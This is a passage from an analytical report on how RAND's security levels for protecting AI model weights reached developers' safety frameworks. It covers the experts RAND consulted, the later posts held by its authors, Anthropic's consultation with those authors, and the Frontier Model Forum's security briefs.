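Vijay Bolina held the same position at Google DeepMind. *Vijay B*, his profile on the organisation-chart website The Org, dates his time at DeepMind from December 2019 to August 2025, which covers RAND's whole project. *Vijay Bolina*, his speaker biography for the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, confirms his job title.

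The evidence for Phil Venables is a little weaker. *Phil Venables*, a biography from the security training organisation SANS, lists him as chief information security officer of Google Cloud, but it is undated. Google Cloud sells computing services and belongs to the same group as Google DeepMind, so RAND might have counted him as either a developer's employee or a security industry expert.

Two other consultants left developers at about the time of the project. Geoffrey Irving led a team at Google DeepMind that worked on making advanced AI behave as intended. The UK's AI Safety Institute announced in February 2024 that he was joining as research director, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). Jade Leung worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, finally as governance lead, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). RAND's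 account of its method gives no interview dates, so RAND may have consulted either of them before or after they left. Until 2021, Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI behave as intended, so he may be one of the four independent experts with past experience at a developer.

Chris Rohlf's employer when RAND consulted him is the hardest to establish. *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, a podcast episode from CSIS, another Washington think tank, introduces him as a security engineer at Meta. But the episode came out on 27 June 2025, according to The AI Policy Podcast's listing (2025), more than a year after RAND's report, so it doesn't show whether he worked at Meta at the time of the consultation.

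Naming these people does not mean that their companies endorsed the report. RAND says that not all of its experts support every recommendation and conclusion, and that the report does not necessarily represent their employers' views. Clinton, for example, could have disagreed with the definition of SL3 and still been acknowledged.

### Vijay Bolina and Google DeepMind's first framework

Bolina contributed to both RAND's report and the Google DeepMind framework that first compared the company's security tiers with RAND's, and is the only person named in both. Google DeepMind credits eight people with developing version 1.0 of its framework in May 2024, under the leadership of seven others, and thanks 26 more, including Bolina, for their contributions.

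He was in charge of the company's security, and the framework includes a table of security measures, so he could plausibly have told the drafters about RAND's levels or corrected their comparisons. But the acknowledgments do not specify what he contributed, and the drafters did not need him to find the levels. RAND's interim report, which they linked beside the first comparison, had been public for months. They also thanked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for its expertise on such safety policies, but did not thank RAND.

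The two documents also place some shared measures at different levels. Google DeepMind asks for level 3 of SLSA, a public standard for verifying where software comes from, at the tier it equates with RAND L3. RAND's final report requires SLSA level 3 at SL4. RAND also places confidential computing at SL4, while Google DeepMind places it at the tier it equates with L5. The comparison is imperfect, because Google DeepMind applies SLSA to its models and RAND applies it to all the software a developer uses. Google DeepMind's drafters were also working from RAND's interim report, which may have arranged the measures differently. Still, the differences are consistent with Google DeepMind's engineers already having their own plan, which Bolina or a colleague then compared with RAND's.

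Bolina could also have brought information from Google DeepMind to RAND. He knew what his company was doing to protect its weights, and RAND was asking people like him for concrete measures. If a measure appears in both documents, he may have suggested it to RAND.

Google DeepMind kept the levels in its framework after Bolina left. They appear in version 3.0, published the following month, and in version 3.1, published in April 2026. His colleagues may have drafted much of version 3.0 while he was still there, but this is less likely for version 3.1. By then the company's use of the levels no longer depended on him, whatever part he had played in introducing them.

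### The VentureBeat interviews of December 2023

When the interim report was new, VentureBeat interviewed Clinton and two of the report's co-authors, Nevo and Dan Lahav. The article covered the dangers of stolen weights and the ways of stealing them, but it did not mention the five security levels or disclose that Clinton had advised RAND. This may have become public only in June 2024, when RAND added acknowledgments to the final report.

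Lahav said that some of the methods of theft were "information security classics" and that others could be specific to AI. The interim report listed 40 methods and the final report listed 38. Experts could contest items on the list, which may explain the difference.

Nevo worried more about future models than current ones. He found it "eminently plausible" that within two years models would matter significantly to national security, for instance because criminals or terrorists could use them to develop biological weapons. He praised the people working to protect model weights, both inside and outside the companies, but thought the industry was not on track to secure them against the attackers who would want them in a few years.

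Clinton largely agreed. He too thought that the openly available models of the day did not pose the biggest risks, and that governments should therefore regulate the most advanced models first. He said there were no experts in AI security to hire, so Anthropic looked for the best security engineers and expected them to learn fast. He also said his team had to protect the weights without slowing down researchers who were eager to publish their results.

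The agreement between Clinton and Nevo does not show that either persuaded the other. Clinton could easily have held these views before RAND contacted him, because he had spent 11 years at Google before joining Anthropic, and Anthropic had already committed in September to stronger security for more dangerous models. The interviews show that Anthropic gave the subject a high priority, since Clinton was one of only three senior leaders who reported to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a company of roughly 300 people.

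### Did consultation lead to adoption?

The case for a link is strongest for Anthropic, which drew on RAND's report before it was published. Anthropic's security chief was one of RAND's consultants, and RAND shared drafts with consultants. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic learned about the report from him or another employee RAND had consulted. That would explain how the company knew about RAND's work so early, but not why it chose to use it.

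Developers may have both advised RAND and adopted its security levels because they wanted to protect their model weights. RAND looked for senior security staff at leading AI companies, and the same companies were writing policies on dangerous models. A company that took the theft of weights seriously was more likely to make time for RAND and to want a scale like RAND's, so it might have adopted the scale even if RAND had interviewed other people.

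The US government gave developers another reason to use the levels. According to VentureBeat, the October 2023 White House executive order required developers of powerful models to document for the federal government how they protected their weights. A common vocabulary would help with that, regardless of who had worked on it.

Some of RAND's benchmarks, including an insider threat programme and restrictions on access, also match what developers already said they were doing. In October 2023 OpenAI said it was investing in safeguards against insiders, and that outsiders could reach its most capable models only through a software interface. Meta had promised to limit access to the weights of its unreleased frontier models to employees whose jobs required it. A developer whose policy resembles RAND's list may therefore be describing its existing practice, which its own staff could have passed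 on to RAND.

The two companies' later decisions also suggest that consultation did not by itself lead to adoption. RAND consulted the security chiefs of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2025, Google DeepMind tied its capability thresholds to numbered levels, while Anthropic only listed the report among other guidance. Google DeepMind adopted RAND's goals but not its benchmark measures, although the interviews had contributed most to those measures. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, yet in May 2025 Anthropic excluded employees with access to weight-processing systems from the threats its ASL-3 standard had to cover.

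A fair test would compare developers that RAND consulted with developers that it did not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. RAND certainly consulted staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and both have referred to its levels in their frameworks. It may also have consulted staff at OpenAI and Meta, if Leung worked at OpenAI and Rohlf at Meta when RAND approached them.

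None of the connections traced above involve the other five developers, but RAND may still have consulted them. It interviewed 14 employees of AI companies, and the connections above account for at most six of them. The rest may be among the other names on RAND's list or among the experts it did not name. A developer with no known consultant therefore cannot be used as an example of a company that RAND did not consult. A company's own account of how it drafted its policy would be better evidence.

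Consultants had an advantage over other readers only until RAND published its interim report in late 2023. Of the references to RAND in the two companies' frameworks, only Anthropic's first is early enough to have required inside knowledge.

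## People who moved between RAND, security firms and developers

None of the six people who wrote RAND's final report is known to have joined an AI developer after it came out. Such a move would be the simplest way for a person to bring the levels into a company, since a researcher who had helped define SL3 could join a developer's security team and write SL3 into its policy. The closest case is Holden Karnofsky. RAND thanked him for his help with the report, and he later led a rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

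A person's move to a developer can explain the company's use of the levels only if the move came before that use and the person worked on security policy there. A document connecting their work at the company with RAND's scale would strengthen the explanation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both referred to RAND's work before the final report came out, so anyone who left RAND after publication was too late to influence those first references. They could still have influenced later decisions, such as Google DeepMind's switch to RAND's numbered levels in February 2025.

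### The six authors after May 2024

Five of the authors worked at RAND when the report came out. The sixth, Dan Lahav, ran the security firm Pattern Labs.

| Author | Position at publication | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Sella Nevo | RAND, director of the Meselson Center | RAND, director of the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (July 2026) |
| Dan Lahav | Pattern Labs, co-founder and chief executive | Same post; the firm is now called Irregular (2026) |
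| Ajay Karpur | RAND | Longview, a funder, as AI programme officer (undated) |
| Jeff Alstott | RAND | RAND, founding director of the Technology and Security Policy Center (April 2025) |
| Yogev Bar-On | RAND | No later position known |
| Henry Alexander Bradley | RAND | No later position known |

Nevo moved in the opposite direction. According to RAND's interview with him, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), he came to RAND from Google, where he led a team that used machine learning for humanitarian work such as forecasting floods. That job had no stated connection with the security of model weights, and he left it before he wrote about the levels. No record links any contacts he may have kept at Google to Google DeepMind's framework.

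Karpur left RAND for Longview, a funder. He leads its grants for AI security, including work to prevent the theft of frontier models, according to his staff profile, *Ajay Karpur*. He may influence which security research gets done, but he doesn't write a developer's policy. Before RAND, he worked at Amazon on machine learning infrastructure for biotechnology, which is not closely related to protecting weights.

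Alstott's career is harder to trace. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a speaker biography dated 26 April, lists his post at RAND alongside a role at the National Science Foundation, an American government agency that funds research. On 1 October 2025 RAND merged his centre with Nevo's to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology. RAND's *Staff*, the new centre's staff page, lists Nevo among its leaders but does not list Alstott. He may have another post at RAND, so his absence from the page is not evidence that he went to a developer.

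Four of the six authors have known later positions, none of them at a developer, and there is no documented move from the author team to a developer's security staff. Bar-On's and Bradley's later positions are not known. Either could have joined a developer without attracting much notice, as could any of RAND's other researchers who knew the levels well.

RAND nevertheless says in its introduction to the interview that Nevo's work on model weights "set a standard for security now used in many frontier AI labs". RAND is describing its own employee and names no companies, and "used" could mean any of the four degrees of uptake.

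Nevo says that his centre at RAND has given frontier developers and the US government recommendations for building data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. This suggests that developers might not need to hire him or his colleagues to get their advice.

### Anthropic consulted the authors directly

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had consulted the team behind RAND's report, then still unpublished, when it drew up its ASL-3 security measures. This is better evidence that RAND's work reached a developer than any job move traced here, because it comes from the developer itself, dates from the first time Anthropic referred to RAND's work, and concerns the security section of the policy.

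Anthropic's staff could ask the authors, so they did not have to rely on what Jason Clinton, the Anthropic security chief whom RAND consulted, remembered from an interview or a draft. This makes his role less important to the explanation, though he may well have introduced the two sides.

Anthropic did not say which authors it had consulted or what it took from them. The interim report came out later that year and had five authors: Nevo, Lahav, Karpur, Alstott and RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Anthropic mentioned the consultation in a sentence about security measures and kept its own tiers, so the consultation may have improved its list of controls without persuading it to adopt RAND's levels.

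### Jason Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust

Matheny was one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust while he was running RAND. He became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Jason Matheny*, and still had that title in April 2026 (RAND, 2026).

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors and, within four years, a majority of them. Anthropic set up the trust so that someone other than investors could hold the board to the company's public mission. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year of searching and interviews.

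The trust's concern with security was general. Anthropic said the trustees might, for example, press its leaders to provide "nation-state level security" for future models. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions, and drafting a list of ASL-3 controls is closer to that kind of work than to choosing directors.

Matheny may have influenced Anthropic's first policy, but the dates do not establish that he did. The trust was public by 28 October 2023, when outside advisers who had worked on it with Anthropic described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The policy had taken effect on 19 September. Since the search for trustees lasted a year, he was probably already in contact with the company's board by then. He also co-wrote the interim report, so he may have been among the authors Anthropic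 consulted. If he was, Anthropic could just as well have consulted him for his knowledge of the report as for his place on the trust.

He was a trustee only until December 2023, when he stepped down to prevent any conflict of interest with RAND's policy work, according to a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not yet cited the final report, and it first named a RAND level more than two years later, so neither was due to his position as a trustee.

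Paul Christiano, another of the first trustees, was also among the experts RAND consulted. He stepped down as a trustee in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute.

The trust is also a less likely explanation because Google DeepMind took up RAND's numbered levels before Anthropic did, despite having no known tie of this kind to RAND's leadership.

### Holden Karnofsky and Anthropic's policy

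Karnofsky worked on the idea behind developers' safety policies before he worked for a developer. In his post about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he and METR developed and pitched the basic idea of such policies in 2023. RAND later thanked him, among others, for contributing to the "editing, reviewing, and strategic thinking" behind its report, but did not specify what he did.

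The Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* lists him as co-founder and chief executive, later co-chief executive, of the funder Open Philanthropy, then as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he wrote about voluntary safety commitments. He says he began to spend much of his time advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, which would be around September 2024. He joined the staff in January 2025. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that Anthropic confirmed that date and his work on the policy. It also reports that he sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, too early for him to have taken RAND's levels there.

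His advisory job cannot explain Anthropic's first reference to RAND, which the company made a year before he started. The second version of the policy, which cited RAND's final report, took effect in October 2024, so he may have seen a draft. But Anthropic had been waiting for that report since 2023 and had little need for him to point it out.

The third version is a stronger case. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, write that Karnofsky led the policy's development and that the policy placed RAND's SL4 among its recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky had moved to Anthropic before the policy named a RAND level, which it did by February 2026. He was in charge of the policy, and published sources connect him with both RAND's report and the text that named the level. None of these sources states that he proposed SL4 or knew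 of it through his work with RAND, and by then anyone at Anthropic could have read the report.

Anthropic did not make stricter promises on weight security during his time there. Williams and Freund conclude that the 2026 version weakened the company's future security commitments. They treat SL4 as another name for the older ASL-4 security standard, but note that Anthropic had never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards.

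Karnofsky explains that he had changed his mind about priorities. He takes responsibility for having stressed the security of weights in the past. He still considers it extremely important, but now has a better sense of how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed programmes by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

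Karnofsky also describes confusion inside Anthropic about what ASL-3 security was for. Some people thought it should stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it was not meant to cover them. He considers the more ambitious goal unrealistic in the time available. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's staff would have had less to disagree about if the company had adopted RAND's definition. In practice, the company concentrated on a few measures, above all limits on how quickly data can leave its systems, which make a very large file slow to steal. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the emphasis on weights drew effort away from ordinary security improvements.

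Karnofsky is the best example of a person who linked RAND's report to a developer's policy. His influence is easier to see in how Anthropic used SL4 than in how it learned of the scale.

### Pattern Labs and Irregular as a contractor

Lahav did not have to change jobs to work with developers. SecurityWeek described him in 2024 as co-founder and chief executive of Pattern Labs, and RAISE Summit's *Dan Lahav* gives him the same titles at Irregular, the firm's new name. He has also kept up his connection with RAND. Irregular's *The AI Security Landscape* records a keynote he gave with Nevo in Paris in 2025.

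Irregular works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*. Sequoia describes Irregular's team as embedded with the developers and mentions in particular its tests of how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Sequoia is an investor in Irregular, so it has a reason to emphasise how close these relationships are.

Those tests help a developer find out whether a model has a dangerous capability. Protecting the model against theft is separate work, and a contractor could run the tests without advising anyone on how to store the weights.

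Irregular has a commercial reason to promote the levels, because its chief executive helped to write them and the firm is therefore well placed to sell help with meeting them. On its web page about the RAND report, it recommends that developers' security teams use the framework to update their threat models and security plans. The page is evidence that Irregular advertises the scale to the kind of customer it has, but not that any customer adopted the scale on its advice.

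Sequoia does not say when Irregular began working with any of the three companies, so the work may have started before or after each company first referred to RAND. Lahav could have been one of the authors Anthropic consulted in 2023, but his co-authorship of the report would have qualified him for that whether or not Anthropic was an Irregular client.

Irregular's technical work with developers could provide better evidence, especially its work on protecting weights while chips are processing them to run a model. A joint paper that set its security goals in terms of SL4 or OC5 would show the firm and a developer using RAND's scale together, but it would have to predate the developer's policy to explain why the scale is there. On present evidence, the contracts gave Lahav regular access to people who could have adopted the levels, but Anthropic's consultation with the authors remains the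 only exchange that a developer has itself connected with its security policy.

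## The Frontier Model Forum's security work

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a nonprofit through which AI developers work together on the safety and security of their most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, both refer to RAND's security levels in their frameworks. The Forum would be a natural place for one developer to hear about the levels from another.

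The Forum's publications give this idea little support. Its main security guidance recommends some of the same controls as RAND but does not mention RAND or the levels. The Forum's later reports on safety frameworks do not mention them either. Members may still have discussed the levels in private.

### How the Forum writes its guidance

The Frontier Model Forum describes its job as identifying best practices, supporting standards and research, and helping people share information. It bases its guidance on what its members already do. Its first security brief, *Foundational Security Practices*, was a short paper dated 31 July 2024. To write it, the Forum gathered what member firms had published about their security and talked to their security experts. It wanted to record approaches the firms agreed on, with comments from outside specialists where possible, and it recommended these approaches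 to frontier AI developers in general.

The Forum used a similar method for *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), combining members' published frameworks with expert opinion and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Forum described the result as a preliminary consensus among its members.

Ideas therefore pass mainly from the developers to the Forum, which can then share one member's practice with the rest. RAND's levels could have spread this way if a member had introduced them and the others had not objected. Google DeepMind was well placed to introduce them, because it had published a comparison of its own security tiers with RAND's levels more than two months before the Forum published its security brief.

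The Forum could include an idea in a brief without every member's support. On 3 February 2025 Meta published an approach in which it identifies outcomes it wants to prevent, then assesses whether a model could help cause them. Four days later, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Forum cited Meta and described such outcome-based thresholds as a promising compromise. Meta had probably told the Forum about its approach beforehand, since four days is a short time to write and review a brief. The Forum did not mention that Google DeepMind switched to RAND's numbered levels in the same week. This is unsurprising, because the brief was about when a model needs extra safeguards, not how strong its security should be.

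Google DeepMind's framework cites RAND rather than the Forum on how to protect model weights, though it cites the Forum on how to write frameworks.

### The 2024 security brief and RAND's benchmarks

The Forum issued its security brief two months after RAND's final report. Its members' security teams could easily have known about that report, since RAND had consulted some of them. Some of the experts the Forum spoke to may also have advised RAND, but the Forum does not name them.

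In the brief, the Forum refers developers to many other sources, including the Cybersecurity Framework and advice on secure software for AI models, both from NIST, the American standards agency. It also recommends ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, the SLSA standard for software supply chains, and the CIS Critical Security Controls, a list of basic defences. It suggests borrowing practices from HIPAA, an American law on health data. The brief does not mention RAND's report, which deals specifically with protecting model weights.

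Several of the Forum's recommendations nevertheless resemble measures in RAND's benchmarks.

| Subject | Forum's recommendation | Place in RAND's benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by more than one person | Two or more privileged administrators must cooperate on security-critical tasks | SL3, for sensitive actions |
| Insider threats | Monitor users' behaviour, log their actions, look for anomalies and train employees | Insider threat programme at SL3 |
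| Layers of defence | The failure of one control, or one set of controls, should not compromise the system | Two independent layers at SL3 |
| Access to weights | Each person and program gets the least access needed for the job | At SL3, staff use the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult |
| Encryption | Encrypt weights in storage and data in transit | Confidential computing at SL4, where available, which also protects data during processing |
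| Origin of software | Consider following SLSA, with no level given | SLSA level 3 at SL4 |
| Decoys for intruders | Not mentioned | SL3 |
| Accomplices who apply for jobs | Vetting of applicants not mentioned | Defences at SL4 |

The closest match is approval by more than one person, which both organisations recommend to stop an insider from acting alone. The Forum adds that it prevents careless mistakes. They could easily have arrived at it separately, since experienced engineers would give similar advice on protecting a valuable file. The Forum says that most of its recommendations draw heavily on existing cybersecurity practice, and RAND got many of its measures from developers' own security staff.

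The Forum also recommends other ordinary good practices in the brief, such as simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and independent checks for signs that an intruder has already got in.

RAND also graded its controls by the attackers they are meant to stop, which the Forum's brief does not do. The Forum recommends one set of practices to frontier developers, whatever their models can do. It discusses insiders, but it does not distinguish criminal groups from states or estimate which of them its recommendations would keep out.

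A developer that followed the whole brief would require two administrators for security-critical tasks and monitor its staff for insider threats, as RAND expects at SL3. But it could still let researchers who need the weights handle the file directly and use no decoys, and so fall short of RAND's SL3 benchmark. An outsider who knew only that a company followed the Forum's advice could not tell which security level it had reached.

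The Forum gives no reason for leaving RAND out. It may have drafted most of the brief before RAND's final report appeared. Competing companies may also find it easier to agree on a list of good practices than on a scale, because with a scale people would ask which level each company has reached. Protection against theft also matters less for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, and Meta's framework allows for publication.

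The Forum presented the brief as the first in a series that would cover practices unique to frontier models in more depth. Two years later, the Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 briefs on all subjects. The later security briefs included papers on AI for cyber defence, AI agents and adversarial distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. None of the titles refers to protecting weights from theft. RAND's levels would fit best in a brief on that subject, so the Forum has had few occasions to mention them.

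### RAND's terms in later publications

The text of six later documents also doesn't mention RAND, its levels or its attacker categories. Most of these documents are on subjects that gave the Forum little reason to discuss the security of model weights.

*Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* has one clause on theft, in which the Forum suggests measures to stop anyone stealing a model with dangerous capabilities. The Forum also advises developers to describe the safeguards they plan at each capability threshold. A developer that does this needs a way to express how much security each threshold calls for, and RAND's levels provide one. Google DeepMind recommended a RAND level for each misuse threshold three months after the brief came out. But it had already announced a plan in May 2024 to match capabilities to security levels, so it did not get the idea from the brief.

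The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the frameworks of all six members. It links to Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 and Anthropic's policy of October 2024, both of which cite RAND. It also notes that Google may adjust its security levels if a model is no more capable than others already widely available, but it does not explain that these levels come from RAND. The passage makes sense without that explanation, because it is about how developers allow for the risks that other companies' models already pose. Still, a developer that relied on this survey to learn what its competitors were doing would not have found out about RAND's scale.

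Later that month, the Forum published *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), on safeguards built into models and the systems around them. The Forum excluded organisational security from the report but listed "infrastructure security measures proportional to threat actors' or models' capabilities" among the tasks for future work. Thirteen months earlier, RAND had published a scale of security levels graded by attacker. The Forum may have meant only that developers still had to build such security, which was true, but it did not direct readers to RAND's plan for doing so.

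The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers how to stop people from using models for hacking. It excludes protection of the models themselves, so it had no need for the security levels. But RAND's attacker categories might have been useful, because the Forum advised developers to state what skills and resources they assume an attacker has. The Forum used terms such as "low-skilled", which are looser than RAND's, and recommended established aids such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. RAND designed its categories for attacks on AI developers, but a developer could also use them to describe the people its model might help.

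In the same report, the Forum found little agreement on what counts as best practice in security. This matters because some members define a dangerous model by the defences it can defeat. Meta, for instance, has a threshold for a model that can, without human help, break into a corporate network protected by best practices. RAND's scale might make such a threshold more definite. The Forum called for more work on a shared definition but did not suggest RAND's scale as a starting point. This is weak evidence that its experts did not routinely think in terms of that scale.

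Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified before a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. His written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), cited the 2024 security brief for the view that "the novelty of frontier AI capabilities does not demand novel security practices". The brief was more cautious and called for a blend of existing and novel approaches. Meserole's view fits RAND's lower levels better than it fits SL5, which RAND thought nobody could yet reach. When he discussed how foreign rivals might obtain the abilities of American models, he focused on distillation and did not mention stolen weights.

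| Document | Date | Coverage of security | Use of RAND's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Foundational Security Practices* | 31 July 2024 | Main subject | None in the text |
| *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* | 8 November 2024 | One clause on theft | None in the text |
| *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* | 7 February 2025 | Thresholds for added safeguards, not security levels | None in the text |
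| *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* | 18 June 2025 | Survey of members' thresholds | None; mentions Google's security levels without their source |
| *Frontier Mitigations* | 30 June 2025 | Excludes organisational security | None |
| *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks* | 13 February 2026 | Excludes protection of the models themselves | None |
| Meserole's testimony | 4 June 2026 | General security practice, AI agents and distillation | None |

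The table omits two documents on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. They are *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) and the Forum's *Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), a comment to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Agent security involves questions such as which tools an agent may use and how it manages its memory, so a scale for protecting weights has no obvious place there. The table also omits the Forum's four earlier comments to US government agencies. It therefore shows only that RAND's terms are missing from the Forum's main guidance on security and frameworks, and the Forum may have used them elsewhere.

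### Private meetings and the information-sharing agreement

The Forum's members also talk privately among themselves, and RAND's levels could have spread that way without appearing in the Forum's publications. In August 2024 the Forum reported that it had begun convening a standing internal group of people who lead work on cyber threats and evaluations. The group discussed the danger from models that are good at hacking, not the protection of model weights. The Forum's website lists a separate workstream on AI security.

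According to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, the Forum has experts review everything it publishes on AI and cyber threats, because such material could help attackers. This review may well keep details of members' defences out of the Forum's reports, but it does not explain why RAND's levels are missing from them, since RAND had already made the levels public.

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as well as cyberattacks. Meserole testified that all six members had joined. A member that caught someone trying to steal its weights could presumably use the agreement to warn the others, and might describe the attacker as OC3. But members can exchange such warnings without agreeing on how strong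 everyone's security should be. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, so legal uncertainty may limit what they tell each other.

The agreement came too late to explain how either company first learned of the levels. Both had referred to RAND's work by May 2024, and Google DeepMind adopted the numbered levels seven weeks before the agreement. Google DeepMind first used the term OC3 after the agreement, and Anthropic named SL4 later still, but by then both had been citing RAND for more than a year.

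The Forum's ordinary meetings are harder to rule out as an influence. They are unlikely to have influenced Anthropic's first policy, which took effect less than two months after the Forum began and a month before the Forum announced an executive director. But by May 2024, staff from Anthropic and Google had had almost ten months to meet there. Someone from Google DeepMind could have heard about RAND's work from a counterpart at Anthropic. They could also have heard about it from their own security chief, Vijay Bolina, or read about it in Anthropic's published policy.

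For a year after Google DeepMind adopted RAND's numbered levels, Anthropic's policy still listed RAND's report as one source of guidance among several. If the Forum's members had agreed in private to use the scale, the two companies would probably have adopted it at about the same time. The Forum's publications are also indirect evidence, because the Forum draws on its private discussions to write them. If members' security experts had used RAND's levels as a shared language, the levels would probably have appeared in at least one of the documents in the table.

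This makes it unlikely that the Forum, as a body, did much to spread the levels, but it gives almost no evidence about whether two security chiefs discussed them after a meeting. An agenda or slides from before a company's first reference to RAND would be better evidence, as would a company's own account of how that reference got into its framework.

Developers outside the Forum, such as xAI, Magic, G42 and NVIDIA, did not have the same access to its members' discussions. They could read its publications, but they could not have learned about RAND's levels from the text of any document in the table. If one of these companies uses the levels, it most likely found them elsewhere.

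## Think-tank reports and comparisons of frameworks

Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum could have learned about RAND's levels from later publications without reading *Securing AI Model Weights* itself. RAND published further research on the security of AI developers, the report's lead author proposed a national programme to reach SL5, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies.

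All of these publications came too late to introduce the levels to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which had both referred to RAND's work by May 2024. They could still have influenced what the two companies did next, or introduced the levels to other developers.

### RAND's study of how to enforce security

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how to get developers to improve their security. The researchers studied seven American schemes that make companies follow security standards, in industries such as nuclear, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

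The agencies and industry bodies behind these schemes acted because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Compliance was harder to secure under schemes with weak inspection or enforcement. Mitch and colleagues also drew out the principles that a scheme's requirements should match each firm's risk and capacity, and that firms should be involved in its design. They then described four options for AI.

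| Option | Who has to comply | Means of enforcement | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, government break-in tests, penalties, suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the federal government | Outside audits, loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium |
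| Industry-led certification | Developers that choose to join | Outside audits, loss of certification | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low | Low |

The researchers did not recommend one option for every case. Policymakers who believe that advanced AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm may have good reason to choose the first option, but a lighter scheme may be enough for those who take a more measured view of the danger.

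The first option would include goals for protection against states, which is how RAND defines SL4 and SL5. But Mitch and colleagues do not mention the levels in their summary. They suggest that the government's requirements could draw on NIST standards, if NIST develops them. An official who read only the summary would have learned several ways to enforce a security standard, but not that RAND had already published a scale. The study therefore did less to spread RAND's terms than one might expect of a follow-up.

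Its main link to developers is the interviews, which gave RAND's researchers another occasion to talk to people in the industry.

### Security levels for know-how

RAND extended the scale on 20 July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal developers' know-how, grouped them into nine categories, and proposed five insight security levels (ISLs). Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

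An insight may fit into a few lines of code, and a visitor may pick it up from a screen, so software defences alone are not enough. The researchers therefore organised their levels around compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the knowledge they need for their work.

- ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend basic security and the ordinary practice of large companies.
- ISL3 adds formal classification of information, compartmentalisation, controls on insider risk, separated networks and checks on suppliers.
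- ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

The upper levels would be harder on researchers than the equivalent levels for weights. A company can secure the file of weights and still let its staff discuss their ideas freely, but at ISL4 it would have to restrict those discussions.

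The report came out twelve days after version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, so it cannot be the reason that version or any earlier one uses RAND's terms. Developers' policies mentioned compartmentalisation before RAND's report did. METR quotes Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, as promising "internal compartmentalization for training techniques and model hyperparameters" (the settings that govern training) at ASL-3. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed restrictions on access to algorithmic secrets among the measures it might take for a high-risk model. RAND may have learned from such policies, but it did not need to, because intelligence services have long compartmentalised their secrets.

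Henry Alexander Bradley, one of the original authors, co-wrote both of these follow-up reports, and Mitch and colleagues thank another, Yogev Bar-On, as a RAND colleague. So neither man cut his ties with RAND to join a developer soon after the final report.

### Nevo's proposal for a national programme

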